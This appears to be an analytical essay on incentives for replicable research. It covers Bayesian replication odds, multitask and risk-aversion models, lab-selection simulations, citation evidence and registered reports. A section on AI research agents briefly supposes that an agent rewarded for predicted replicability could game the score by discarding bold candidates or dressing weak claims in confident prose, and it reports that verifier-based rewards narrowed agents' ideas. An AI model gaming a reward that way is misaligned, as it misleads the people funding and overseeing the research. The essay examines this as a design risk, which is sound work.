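Wilson and colleagues describe the same problem in the published literature as a whole. In their simulation of social psychology, experiments averaged about 23 participants, and the average effect was 0.22 standard deviations across all experiments but 0.43 among those with significant results. With enormous samples, nearly every experiment would be significant, and the average among significant results would fall to 0.22 because significance would no longer screen out small effects. They even suggest that maximising sample size "could be considered the ultimate questionable research practice". That seems too harsh, since large samples also measure each effect precisely and readers can ignore the trivial ones. But a score that records only the chance of significance would not help readers identify which effects are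 trivial.

Real scores also vary because studies differ in power, so the prior explains only part of the differences between them. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* estimated the chance that a result with a p-value of exactly .05 would replicate in a study of the same size. In three fields of experimental research, that chance was between 10% and 25%, far below the 50% in the table for a long shot. The paper attributes this to low power in the original studies, whereas the table uses a power of 0.8. In experimental economics, a result needed a p-value below .00006 to have an 80% chance of replicating, and about one finding in six had a p-value that low.

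Low power also makes studies less informative than the table suggests. Suppose there is a 16% chance that a just-significant result in experimental economics reflects an effect close to zero. According to the paper's estimates, a successful replication of the same size lowers that chance to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, since small studies often miss real effects. In the true-or-false model with 80% power, a failed replication would raise it to 48%.

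### Bits are not importance

Information gain is a better guide than predicted replicability to how much we learn from a study, but it doesn't measure research importance. If each claim is as likely to be true as false, testing whether shoppers prefer a green button to a blue one gives 0.48 bits of information, the same as testing whether a cheap drug prevents strokes. An agent rewarded for information gain could specialise in trivial questions whose answers are hard to predict.

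Likely claims can also be worth testing when a lot depends on them. Suppose doctors are 98% sure that a widely used drug is safe. A study with the properties assumed here would provide only 0.04 bits of information on average, but it has about a one in five chance of a negative result, which would raise the chance that the drug is unsafe from 2% to 9%. That might be enough to change what doctors prescribe to millions of people. A claim with a prior of 1% could also be the best one to test if the test is cheap and the claim would transform a field if true. In both cases, the value of the test depends on how likely the result is to change what people do and how much they would gain from the change.

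Wilson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about where to spend money on replication. They see original studies as a cheap screening process, and would reserve large replications for findings that other scientists have started to rely on. They suggest that major funders set aside 10% or more of their budgets for these replications. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* also favours concentrating replication on influential findings, especially implausible ones. Rewarding predicted replicability would tend to discourage authors from publishing implausible findings, including the few that would have replicated.

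### Weaker claims are safer claims

So far the author has raised the score by choosing a different question. It is also possible to keep the question and claim less. Compare four statements about savings reminders:

- Reminders change how much people save.
- Reminders increase how much people save.
- Reminders increase saving by at least 10%.
- Reminders increase saving by at least 10% in every age group.

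Each statement implies the one before it, so it can't be more probable than that one, whatever the evidence. For the same reason, a claim that joins two others with "and" can't be more probable than either of them.

Adding claims to a paper also usually lowers the chance that all of them replicate, even if they are all true. Suppose a paper makes two true claims, and a replication has an 80% chance of confirming each. If the tests are independent, both claims succeed 64% of the time. If the tests are related, the figure could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. With three independent tests, all three claims succeed 51% of the time. Precise predictions are riskier still. Even if reminders raise saving by exactly 10%, a new study's estimate will reach 10% only about half the time, however many people take part.

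The usual criterion doesn't test precise predictions. It would count the third statement as a success if reminders had any significant positive effect, so an author who correctly predicted the size of the effect would get no more credit than one who predicted only its direction. If a funder started testing the size too, authors could protect their scores by leaving it out of their claims.

In SCORE, authors had little opportunity to do this, because the organisers chose the claims from existing papers. A research agent that writes its own claims has much more freedom. Herzenstein and colleagues found that vaguely written papers were less likely to replicate, so a model that reads the text may penalise vague writing. The agent could avoid that penalty by describing a very weak claim in detailed, confident prose.

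The philosopher Karl Popper thought this conflict between probability and what scientists want applied to all of science. He argued that the more a statement rules out, the more content it has and the less probable it is. For example, "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" is less probable than "it will rain on Friday" because it rules out more kinds of weather. Popper added that knowledge grows when scientists replace their theories with ones that have more content. Newton's theory, for example, covered the motions of both planets and falling bodies, which Kepler and Galileo had described separately. Since more content means lower probability, scientists can't aim for both growth and high probability, and anyone who only wanted to be right could stick to statements with almost no content.

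The main reply comes from Bayesian philosophers, who treat probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. They accept that a bold theory starts out less probable than a cautious one, but point out that evidence can make it probable. In the model used here, one positive study raises a claim's probability from 9% to 61%, and a second, independent one raises it to 96%. The claim's predicted replicability is then 0.77, close to that of a claim that everyone believed from the start. On this view, scientists want informative theories that the evidence has made probable. Improbability has no value in itself, since anyone can make a theory less probable by adding an arbitrary guess to it. Popper would have agreed with that last point, because he also required a good theory to pass new and severe tests.

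The reply shows that scientists should care about probability, but it doesn't justify rewarding probability alone. Evidence can make a bold claim probable, but a weaker version of the claim is always at least as probable on the same evidence, so an author rewarded only for probability still does best by claiming less. The Bayesian answer is to value content and probability together. One simple way is to multiply a claim's probability by Popper's measure of its content, which is one minus its prior probability. Before any study, this gives 0.08, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.02 for the four priors in the table, so the claim with even odds scores much higher than the others.

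The bold claim's score also depends on when the scheme pays. A scheme that pays on the first positive result would score the claim at 0.50, and the score reaches 0.77 only after a second study. The claim's author would have to pay for that study before seeing any benefit. A claim with a prior of 0.09 gets two positive results in a row about 6% of the time, compared with about 63% for a claim with a prior of 0.98.

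## How the reward changes which projects are chosen

A higher score for likely claims matters only if the reward influences what people study. Career rewards do seem to influence this. *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026) describes research that followed 13,000 US science and engineering faculty. They published heavily in the years before tenure. Afterwards, those in laboratory sciences kept up the pace, while those in fields such as mathematics and economics published less because they had branched out. Dashun Wang, one of the researchers, concluded that people take more risks once they have tenure.

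A reward for predicted replicability could draw researchers' effort away from work the reward doesn't measure, or make them less willing to risk failure. It could also determine which labs survive and train the next generation. That would change science even if no researchers changed their behavior in response to the reward.

### Effort follows the measurement

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid according to pupils' test scores may work harder but may also neglect whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. For a researcher, the measured part could be making results replicable, through larger samples and extra checks, while the unmeasured part could be finding and developing an important question.

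In the model, the employer pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for measured performance. Workers increase their effort on each part of the job until the extra pay no longer makes up for the extra effort, and extra effort on the unmeasured part earns no extra pay.

Suppose a researcher on a fixed salary is happy to spend 20 hours a week on each part. Let x be the change in hours spent on replicability and y the change in hours spent on the question, and let the personal cost of these changes be (x² + y² + xy)/2. The xy term makes each activity more tiring when there is more of the other. If every extra hour on replicability earns a bonus of a, the researcher does best when

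x + y/2 = a and y + x/2 = 0

The second equation gives y = −x/2, so each hour the bonus adds to replicability reduces the time spent on the question by half an hour. Suppose also that the value of the research is the square root of the product of the two amounts of time, so the research is worth nothing if either amount is zero.

| Bonus | Hours on replicability | Hours on the question | Value of the research |
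|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 28 | 16 | 21.2 |
| 15 | 40 | 10 | 20.0 |
| 24 | 52 | 4 | 14.4 |

A small bonus improves the research because the extra rigour is worth more than the lost thinking time. With the largest bonus, the researcher works 56 hours a week and produces the least valuable research. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same comparison in their formula for the best bonus, which takes the value of more effort on the measured part and subtracts the value of the effort this displaces. If the displaced effort is worth more, the best bonus is zero or negative.

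The effect is stronger if each hour spent on one part is an hour taken from the other. Any bonus for the measured part, however small, then reduces the time spent on the unmeasured part to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays a flat fee, even though the homeowner could reward punctuality. This result assumes that people do some good work without a bonus, which seems fair for researchers, since many would pursue important questions anyway.

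According to the model, a bonus may be safe if the two activities help each other, because rewarding one then increases both. For example, a lab that builds a more precise instrument to raise its scores may find new questions easier to study. A bonus may also be safe if employers split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A funder could pay replication teams for measured reliability and pay a salary to the people who look for new ideas.

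### Why rewarding work discourages risk

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, explain why scientists might avoid risky projects even when everyone wants more of them. In their model, each scientist does one study and chooses how hard to work and how risky the project is. Scientists dislike effort, but choosing a riskier project doesn't directly make them worse off. A riskier project is more likely to produce nothing publishable, but its results are more valuable if it works.

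The scientific community hands out jobs and prestige, and it sees only the results. It chooses the reward scheme that makes scientists as well off as possible, within a budget that grows with the value of what they produce. Scientists dislike risking their livelihoods.

When a project fails, the community can't tell whether the scientist was bold or lazy. To encourage effort, it has to reward a publication more than a failure, which makes risky projects less attractive. Very large rewards for major discoveries could restore the incentive to take risks. But many bold scientists would then receive little reward for their work, so scientists as a group prefer to spread rewards more evenly and accept slower progress.

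In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, a fully diligent scientist who takes on risk r has a probability r of producing nothing publishable, and the average value of a published result is also r. Expected output is therefore r(1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 when r is one half. Under the scheme that scientists prefer, output is about 0.203, or 19% lower, because they take less risk and work less. If the community could observe effort, it would give everyone who did the agreed work the same reward whatever the result, and output would return to 0.25.

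Gross and Bergstrom's proof that scientists take too little risk covers only the case where effort affects the chance of publication but not the value of what gets published. A second numerical example, in which effort affects both, also shows too little risk-taking, but Gross and Bergstrom can't rule out exceptions. Their model also doesn't account for scientists' ability to combine safe and risky projects over a career.

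Paying for predicted replication discourages bold claims less than paying for actual replication, because researchers don't bear the luck of the second study. Suppose a bold claim has a 50% chance of replicating and a safer one has an 80% chance. If a funder pays 1 unit for a successful replication, a researcher with the bolder claim receives either 1 or nothing. If the funder pays the forecast instead, that researcher receives 0.5 for certain. Gross and Bergstrom's example measures the benefit of a payment by its square root, which captures the dislike of gambling. On that measure, the bolder claim is worth 63% as much to a researcher as the safer one under payment for actual replication, and 79% as much under payment for forecasts.

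In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the community sustains some risk-taking by giving larger rewards for more valuable results. But a forecast of replication doesn't reward a result more for being more valuable. In the numerical example, if every publishable result earned the same reward, scientists would choose r = 0, and every study would succeed but produce a worthless result. A score that also fell with risk would strengthen the incentive to avoid risk. Risk in the model is the chance of having nothing to publish, not of failing to replicate, but long shots usually carry both risks.

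A payment based on a forecast made from the proposal rewards only the choice of project, because researchers receive the same amount however well they carry out the study. Musser reports that an earlier analysis by Gross and Bergstrom found that funders who judge research before it is done naturally favour projects likely to succeed. Bergstrom mentions a European programme for high-risk research that boasted of major advances from 80% of its projects. Bergstrom would prefer agencies to fund people and evaluate their work afterwards.

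A funder could use the same forecasts to protect researchers who take risks. If forecasters gave a project a 20% chance of success before it began, its failure is only weak evidence that the researcher was lazy. The funder could then renew the grant after checking that the work was sound.

### Selection without intent

O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated a community of 100 labs in which nobody responds to incentives. Each lab is equally likely to start as conservative or risk-taking. A conservative lab's projects succeed 80% of the time, and each success earns 1 unit of credit. Each risk-taking lab has its own success rate, which is usually low, sometimes zero and always well below 80%. Its successes earn more, and O'Connor varied the payoff from 2 to 20 units.

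After each round, an old lab closes, and the lab with the most credit in a random sample founds a replacement, much as a student leaves to start a new group. New labs stay conservative or risk-taking like their parents, and conservative ones also keep the 80% success rate. A new risk-taking lab inherits its parent's success rate with a probability that O'Connor varied from 0 to 1, and otherwise its rate is drawn again. The reasoning is that students can easily repeat conservative work, such as documenting another salamander, but may not be able to repeat a success like Einstein's.

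Conservative labs tended to take over when success was rarely inherited, and risk-taking labs when it usually was, because risk-taking labs with high success rates founded successful lineages. Risk-taking could also spread when risky projects earned less on average than conservative ones. In one setting, risk-taking labs never inherited success and earned 10 for each success. The two types took over equally often, even though the average risky project earned only about 0.5, compared with 0.8 for a conservative one.

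This happened because selection favours the labs that earn the most credit, and risk-taking labs vary more. Over 100 projects in this setting, a conservative lab can expect 80 units of credit. The average risk-taking lab can expect about 51, but the best possible one, with a success rate of 18%, can expect 180. Stronger competition therefore helped risk-takers, contrary to the view that it makes scientists more cautious. Competition may also lead individuals to take more risks. Bergstrom told Musser about a student who was willing to take big risks because the odds of an academic career were already so poor.

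O'Connor presents the simulation as a demonstration of what could happen, not as an estimate for any real field. It suggests why a replicability score could be worse for risky work than a reward for discoveries. A score can't exceed 1, so a lab couldn't make up for many failures with one very large success. If each success earned at most 1 unit, the best risk-taking lab in the setting above could expect no more than 18 units over 100 projects, and selection would favour conservative labs whether or not success was inherited.

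### The distortion that already exists

These arguments carry more weight because scientists' current rewards don't encourage reliable work on important questions. Supporters of a replicability score can reasonably say that it would correct an existing bias.

Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that science runs on a priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to the first person to publish it. Peer reviewers can check the methods but don't repeat the experiment, so authors get credit whether or not the finding replicates. Other researchers have little reason to try to replicate it. A successful replication isn't new, and journals are reluctant to publish a failed one because a negative result is often inconclusive. According to Romero, direct replications make up less than 1% of published findings in the social sciences.

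Romero's main example is the psychologist Daryl Bem, who published nine experiments in 2011 that seemed to show people sensing the future. The experiments involved more than 1,000 participants and met the usual standards of the field. When another team failed to replicate the effect in three labs, the journal that had published Bem's paper rejected the team's paper because it did not accept direct replications.

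Rewards for publication can also make methods worse. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built the simulation that O'Connor later adapted. In their version, every scientist is honest, but labs differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false positives. Careful labs finish fewer studies, journals publish new findings only if they are positive, and labs with more credit are more likely to pass on their methods. Over time, effort declines and false findings increase.

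Smaldino and McElreath then made half of all studies replications and penalised a lab 100 times the value of a new finding whenever one of its results failed to replicate. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it, because some careless labs escaped detection by luck and outperformed everyone else. Data from real studies are at least consistent with this result. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period.

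In the multitask model's terms, new positive results are the part of the job that is currently measured, and rigour is neglected. Adding some reward for rigour should help, as the small bonus did in the earlier example. Forecasts also have an advantage over actual replications as a deterrent, because they take little enough effort to cover every paper. A careless lab therefore can't escape because nobody checked its work.

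Whether this works could depend on how a funder adds up the scores. Smaldino and McElreath compare two kinds of lab, both with 80% power and both testing hypotheses of which 10% are true. The careful lab has a false-positive rate of 5% and starts a study in 62.5% of rounds, while the careless lab has a false-positive rate of 20% and starts one in 76.5%. If they test only new hypotheses, over 100 rounds the careful lab publishes about 8 positive results, of which 64% are true, and the careless lab about 20, of which 31% are true.

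Suppose accurate forecasters score these papers on how likely they are to replicate in a careful lab. The careful lab's papers average 0.52 and the careless lab's average 0.26. A funder who pays for each paper in proportion to its score would still pay the careless lab more, 5.2 units against 4.1 for the careful lab. Paying by the average score would favor the careful lab, but it would also encourage labs to publish only their safest claims. And real forecasters might not spot the difference between the labs, because false-positive rates are hard to judge from a published paper.

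Funders could correct the bias without scoring claims. *Publish without Bias or Perish without Replications* (Ventura, 2022) models a population in which some researchers make discoveries and others check them, and each type earns less as it becomes more common. The share who check settles at R/(R + D), where R is the credit for a replication multiplied by how often checkers publish, and D is the credit for a discovery multiplied by how often discoverers publish. If a discovery earns twice as much credit as a replication but discoverers publish half as often, half of all researchers will be checkers. Doubling the credit for replications raises that share to two thirds.

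Ventura finds that reducing the bias against negative results also increases the share of researchers who check others' work, and argues that researchers will be more careful when others are likely to check theirs. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation gives less reason for optimism about this deterrent. Still, an advantage of paying people to replicate studies is that authors don't earn more just by choosing a claim everyone already believes.

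The priority rule also encourages scientists to try different approaches, which a replicability score would not. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that scientists who want credit will spread out across approaches, since anyone who joins a crowded one has to share the credit if it succeeds. Under a replicability score, however, the twentieth lab to study a familiar effect would earn at least as much as the first, because earlier successes make another one more likely. Romero objects that spreading out benefits science only if the resulting discoveries are replicable, and they often are not. Some reward for replicability would therefore improve on the present system, but replacing the credit for discovery with it would remove a reason to try different approaches.

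### What a research agent would choose

The problem that Gross and Bergstrom describe is easier to avoid with research agents, because an agent has no livelihood to protect and a developer can record its work instead of inferring effort from success. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's flat fee has no real equivalent for agents, because a constant reward would not train an agent to do anything.

Selection matters more, because an agent can generate many claims and discard nearly all of them. If it generates n candidates with prior probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and its scores rank them by their priors, the top-scoring claim has an expected prior of n/(n + 1). That is 0.67 for 2 candidates, 0.91 for 10 and 0.99 for 100. The information-gain formula used earlier gives about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.02 bits for a first study of claims with those priors, so going from 2 candidates to 100 reduces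 what the agent learns from the study by about 95%.

Less accurate scores would weaken this effect, because the top-scoring claim would often not be the most likely one. An agent with accurate forecasts could instead keep the candidate whose probability is closest to 50%.

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a research agent on predicted replicability, so the evidence comes from agents with other rewards. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to reproduce figures from published machine-learning papers, with another AI system judging how faithfully it did so. On new tasks from papers that apply AI to science, Faraday scored higher on average than the much larger models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Despite its title, the study doesn't test a reward for predicted replicability.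 The researchers also chose the papers, so Faraday couldn't raise its reward by picking easier claims.

The closest comparison is *REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to propose improvements to software such as recommender systems. It rewarded the model for ideas that a second model, the verifier, predicted would work, after training the verifier on past changes that had succeeded or failed. The predicted success of the first model's ideas rose on the kind of task it had trained on but not on other tasks, and its ideas became concentrated in a few families of methods.

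Zou and colleagues tested three verifiers and found that the narrowing was worse with more accurate ones. The most common family made up 49.1% of the ideas with a verifier that ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55% of the time, 58.8% with one that was correct 67% of the time, and 62.5% with one that was correct 83% of the time. The narrowing was also easy to miss, because measures of variety in wording changed by only 2% to 8% during training, while measures of variety in method changed by 18% to 29%. This experiment concerns predicted performance, not replicability, but it supports the concern that a more accurate forecaster can make a reward more restrictive.

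Rewarding actual results doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, ran the experiments a model proposed and rewarded it for the measured results. The average idea improved but the best one didn't, because the model converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement. They also tried an evolutionary search, which kept successful ideas but reserved part of each round for new ones. It found a training method that reached 69.4% accuracy on a mathematics task, versus 48.0% for the baseline.

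Agents also tend to stay close to familiar methods even when replicability isn't rewarded. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined the best solutions that agents produced for a range of AI development tasks and classed only 3 of 252 as novel. Scientists who choose among an agent's ideas may add to this caution. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), an idea's perceived chance of success had a weight of 0.31 in scientists' choices, compared with 0.12 for its novelty.

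Developers may soon be able to reward agents more widely for the predicted success of their ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains a model to predict which of two research ideas will perform better. A developer could use the model's predictions to reward an agent that proposes ideas. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains an agent to propose ideas with high potential impact.

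Developers can limit the narrowing if they look for it. Zou and colleagues reduced the reward for families of methods that usually scored well, but exempted the best idea from each family in a batch. In a real recommender system, the corrected model found a successful idea within three attempts 83% of the time, compared with 79% without the correction. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) left the reward unchanged and let an agent test only proposals that another model rated as surprising enough. The agent's best methods became more novel, and they scored higher than without the filter on one of the two problems tested and equally well on the other.

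## What the data say about replicability, novelty and impact

Rewarding predicted replicability would do the most harm if influential claims were usually the least likely to replicate. Replication projects have retested hundreds of papers, so we can roughly test this by comparing how often scientists cite the papers that replicated and the ones that failed. Citations are a crude measure of importance, but most of the available studies rely on them.

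### More citations for papers that failed

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, reported the best-known evidence of a conflict between replicability and impact. They combined three projects that had tried to replicate experiments from leading journals: 41 papers from psychology, 18 from economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. Experts had bet in prediction markets on whether each of the 80 papers would replicate. Forty failed to replicate by the usual criterion.

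By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had about 153 more citations on average than the papers that replicated, or almost 16 more a year, after adjusting for differences between the three projects. The average paper in *Nature* or *Science* received about 40 citations a year at the time, and the average paper in the psychology journals 3 to 6. The gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, although it did not differ significantly between the three projects. It remained when Serra-Garcia and Gneezy controlled for features such as the number of authors and where the experiment took place.

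Papers with lower market prices also had more citations, and the statistical power of the original studies did not fully explain this. This result bears most directly on a reward for predicted replicability because the prices are forecasts. A funder who had paid these authors in proportion to the market price would have tended to pay less for the more cited papers.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of the papers citing the failed studies after the replication results came out acknowledged the failure, so the extra citations did not come from critics. The share was 15% for the *Nature* and *Science* papers, 12% for psychology and 9% for economics. The citing papers were also about as influential as those that cited replicable work, averaging 25.6 citations compared with 23.7.

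Later studies differ on whether a failed replication reduces a paper's citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in the citation gap, but their data ended only a year or so after the *Nature* and *Science* replications. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that their citations fell by an average of 14% over 14 years. The decline grew with time, so a short follow-up could easily miss it.

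Studies in economics find no citation penalty for negative replications, even over longer follow-ups. Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, began with 204 replicated studies, 111 of which had received a negative verdict. They matched as many as they could to unreplicated papers with similar year-by-year citation histories. After the replications appeared, the studies with negative verdicts did not lose citations relative to their matches. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, also found no penalty for papers criticized in *American Economic Review* comments, even when a comment identified serious problems.

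Retraction carries a much larger penalty. Coupé and Reed cite an estimate that retracted biomedical papers receive 65% fewer citations a year than comparable papers. But journals retract papers only for misconduct or major errors, so most authors whose claims fail to replicate lose little. This strengthens the case for giving reliability some weight in rewards.

### Lax reviewers or risky claims

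Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors relax their standards when a result is interesting. Traders in the markets could tell which findings were doubtful, so expert reviewers presumably could too, but the journals published those findings anyway. This explanation is plausible, but Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge they couldn't test it, partly because they had no data on rejected papers.

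If they are right, the conflict could arise entirely from how journals choose papers. Suppose researchers submit 100 papers to a journal, half of them interesting and half of them reliable, and the two qualities are unrelated. 25 papers have both qualities, 25 are only interesting, 25 are only reliable and 25 are neither. If the journal rejects only the last group, all of its uninteresting papers will be reliable, but only half of its interesting ones will be. Anyone who studied the published papers would find that interesting work was less reliable, although no such pattern existed among the submissions.

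A reader of Gelman and Ting's *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a blog post that borrows the paper's title, suggested another explanation. Strange or extreme results are more likely to be flukes, and they also attract more attention. In that case, the pattern would appear even if reviewers applied the same standard to every paper, and they would have to be stricter with surprising papers to prevent it.

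If journals create the conflict between interest and reliability, researchers have plenty of ideas that are both interesting and reliable, and a funder's reward for replicability would mainly discourage work that gets published only because it is interesting. But if interesting claims are inherently less likely to be true, the same reward would push researchers towards duller claims. Citation data from published papers can't show which explanation is right.

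Gelman and Ting object to calling a paper "nonreplicable" because one replication missed a significance threshold. Their criticism has some force, because the relationship between replicability and citations narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) when Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the relative size of the replicated effect instead. By that measure, a paper whose replicated effect was as large as the original had about 85 fewer citations than one whose replicated effect was zero. Gelman also points out that the press release said papers that failed to replicate had "153 times more" citations, when the study had found 153 more.

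Serra-Garcia and Gneezy chose projects that had set rules for which papers to include. This makes it less likely that replicators distorted the comparison by picking famous papers they expected to fail, as another reader of the post suspected. The result does depend on comparing papers within each project. When all the projects are pooled without adjustments, the correlation between citations and the replication's p-value is slightly negative, so more-cited papers had, if anything, slightly stronger replications. One likely reason is that papers in *Nature* and *Science* were cited more than the psychology papers and also replicated more often (62% against 39%).

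### Little or no link in larger samples

The conflict is hard to find in psychology alone. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that the citation gap is small and not significant when they use only the psychology project and include all of its replications of significant findings. According to Coupé and Reed, two other teams also found no difference in citations in that project.

Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, used a larger set of 190 replications from eight sources in psychology, 80 of them successful. Citations did not predict which claims would replicate. The data were 13 times more likely if there was no link than under the alternative they tested, though this ratio depends partly on how large a link the alternative allows. Their main estimate was slightly positive and, taken at face value, implies that doubling a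 paper's citations would raise its chance of replicating from 42% to about 46%. When citations were the only predictor, the estimate was close to zero.

This result does not clearly contradict Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, because the samples differ. Both include the same large psychology project, but Dougherty and Horne have no economics project and lack the project on *Nature* and *Science*, where the gap was largest. They also include the Many Labs projects, which Serra-Garcia and Gneezy left out because the organisers had picked the papers. If organisers favour famous findings that they expect to replicate, including these projects could hide a real conflict between replicability and impact.

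Dougherty and Horne also examined statistical evidence in about 45,000 articles. Articles with at least one reporting error that changed whether a result was significant averaged 52 citations, compared with 47 for articles without one. Journals with high impact factors, whose recent papers are cited often, had fewer of these errors but slightly weaker evidence for their significant results. These differences are too small to help judge an individual paper. Lewandowsky and Oberauer, who used citations to represent scientific interest in a simulation, likewise concluded that citations don't predict replicability.

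In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2026), Anna Lou Abatayo and 85 colleagues correlated the replicability, reproducibility and robustness of claims in SCORE with other possible indicators of credibility. The median absolute correlation was 0.08, and the range was 0.01 to 0.55. Even the median may be mostly noise, because in samples of 164 papers, the number that SCORE replicated, half of all correlations between unrelated measures would be larger than 0.05 in absolute value.

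The median of 0.08 can't be treated as the correlation between replicability and impact, because the Center for Open Science gives disciplinary norms and journal policies as examples of the other indicators and does not mention citations. The median also ignores direction, so we can't tell from it whether replicability conflicts with anything. The finding is mainly evidence against using an easily measured feature of a paper as a substitute for testing the paper's claims. The Center for Open Science similarly concludes that there are probably no broadly applicable shortcuts to establishing whether findings are valid and reliable.

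The ranking of disciplines depends heavily on whether the measure is replicability or reproducibility. Education had the highest estimated replicability (63%) but the lowest reproducibility (25%), while economics had the lowest replicability (43%) and nearly the highest reproducibility (70%). The estimates are uncertain, but a funder who paid for replicability could end up favouring a different field from one who paid for reproducibility.

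In at least one field, more reliable work gets more citations. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that papers published from 2013 to 2020 received about 3.4 more citations on average, or roughly 30% more, if their models could be reproduced. This result concerns reproducibility rather than replicability, and teams that publish working models may also be better in other ways. But other researchers can build on a model that runs, so reliability could plausibly increase a paper's influence.

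None of these studies could reliably detect a weak link. A simple correlation has to exceed about 0.22 to be statistically significant in a sample of 80 papers, and about 0.14 in a sample of 190. Researchers would need about 1,200 replicated papers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.08. The evidence is therefore inconsistent with a strong conflict between replicability and citations across psychology, but there could be a modest one, and a larger one in the most prestigious general journals.

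### Surprising claims

Surprise fits the earlier calculations better than citations do, because a surprising claim is one that people thought unlikely. The Open Science Collaboration retested 100 psychology studies, and participants in the project rated how surprising each original finding was. Dougherty and Horne reanalysed these ratings and found that more surprising findings were less likely to replicate. They estimate that for a claim with a 50% chance of replicating, one extra point of surprise would lower that chance to about 34%, with a plausible range of 23% to 47%.

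They are cautious about this result. The range excludes an effect of zero, but their other test, which compares how well the data fit a link and no link, came out close to neutral. They also did not preregister the analysis. Still, the result agrees with other studies they cite, in which findings that people considered unlikely replicated less often, and with what the formula for positive predictive value predicts. The evidence that replicability conflicts with surprise is therefore stronger than the evidence that it conflicts with citations.

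Replicability need not conflict with importance, because how surprising a claim is doesn't determine how much it matters. Surprising findings were somewhat more common in journals with higher impact factors. Dougherty and Horne argue that if these journals do publish less likely claims, they should demand stronger evidence, but the evidence in the journals' papers was slightly weaker.

*Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science* (Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect reliability and importance to go together in the long run. They argue that theory and prediction can't develop from findings that don't replicate, and that replicable findings let researchers ask what an effect means and whether the interpretation is valid. On this view, a surprising claim contributes little until someone replicates it.

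### Registered reports

Registered reports, a reform already in use, offer some evidence about whether science can become more reliable without becoming duller. In this format, a journal reviews the question and methods and agrees to publish the paper before anyone knows the results. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy recommend it because it stops editors from choosing papers for remarkable findings. Critics worry that it favours cautious projects.

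Soderberg and colleagues (2021), in *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports*, asked 353 researchers to review papers from a set of 29 registered reports in psychology and neuroscience and 57 comparable ordinary papers. The registered reports scored clearly higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis. On a scale from −4 to 4, they also scored 0.13 points higher for novelty (uncertainty range −0.24 to 0.49) and 0.22 points higher for creativity (−0.14 to 0.58). The data are therefore compatible with a small loss on either measure, but not with a large one.

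Authors choose whether to submit a registered report, and the first to try it may have been unusually creative or careful. The format also creates a different incentive from a replicability score. It guarantees publication whatever the result, so an author with an unlikely idea can still publish if the idea turns out to be wrong. A replicability score would reward that author less from the start. The results suggest that more rigorous methods needn't make research less novel, but they don't show that rewarding likely claims would be harmless.

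Protzko and colleagues' study of replicability under rigorous methods can't help to settle the matter, because its journal retracted it in 2024.

### Why correlations can't show what a new reward would do

The researchers who wrote these papers all worked under the existing rewards, and none of them chose a question or wrote an abstract to raise a replicability score. Even a perfectly measured correlation among such papers might be of very little use for predicting what researchers would do if a funder started paying for the score.

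A simple model shows why. Suppose every researcher has ten ideas, and each idea has two independent random values between 0 and 1, one for importance and one for replicability. Each researcher pursues only the idea that the reward favours most and publishes the result.

| What the reward favours | Average importance of published work | Average replicability of published work | Correlation between them |
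|---|---|---|---|
| Importance only | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Replicability only | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0 |
| The sum of the two | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.26 |

If a funder rewarded replicability instead of importance, the average importance of published papers would fall from 0.91 to 0.50, because researchers would no longer choose their most important ideas. Importance and replicability would be uncorrelated among published papers under either reward. Anyone who studied only the papers published under the old reward might therefore wrongly conclude that a funder could reward replicability without reducing importance.

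A negative correlation can mislead in the opposite direction. When papers are rewarded for the sum of importance and replicability, an important paper can get published with weaker replicability and a replicable one with less importance, much as in the example of the journal. The correlation of −0.26 might look like evidence of a harmful conflict, although the papers do well on both measures. The citation gap that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found could therefore occur in a system that balances importance and replicability reasonably well, and the null result from Dougherty and Horne could occur in one where a new reward would do serious damage.

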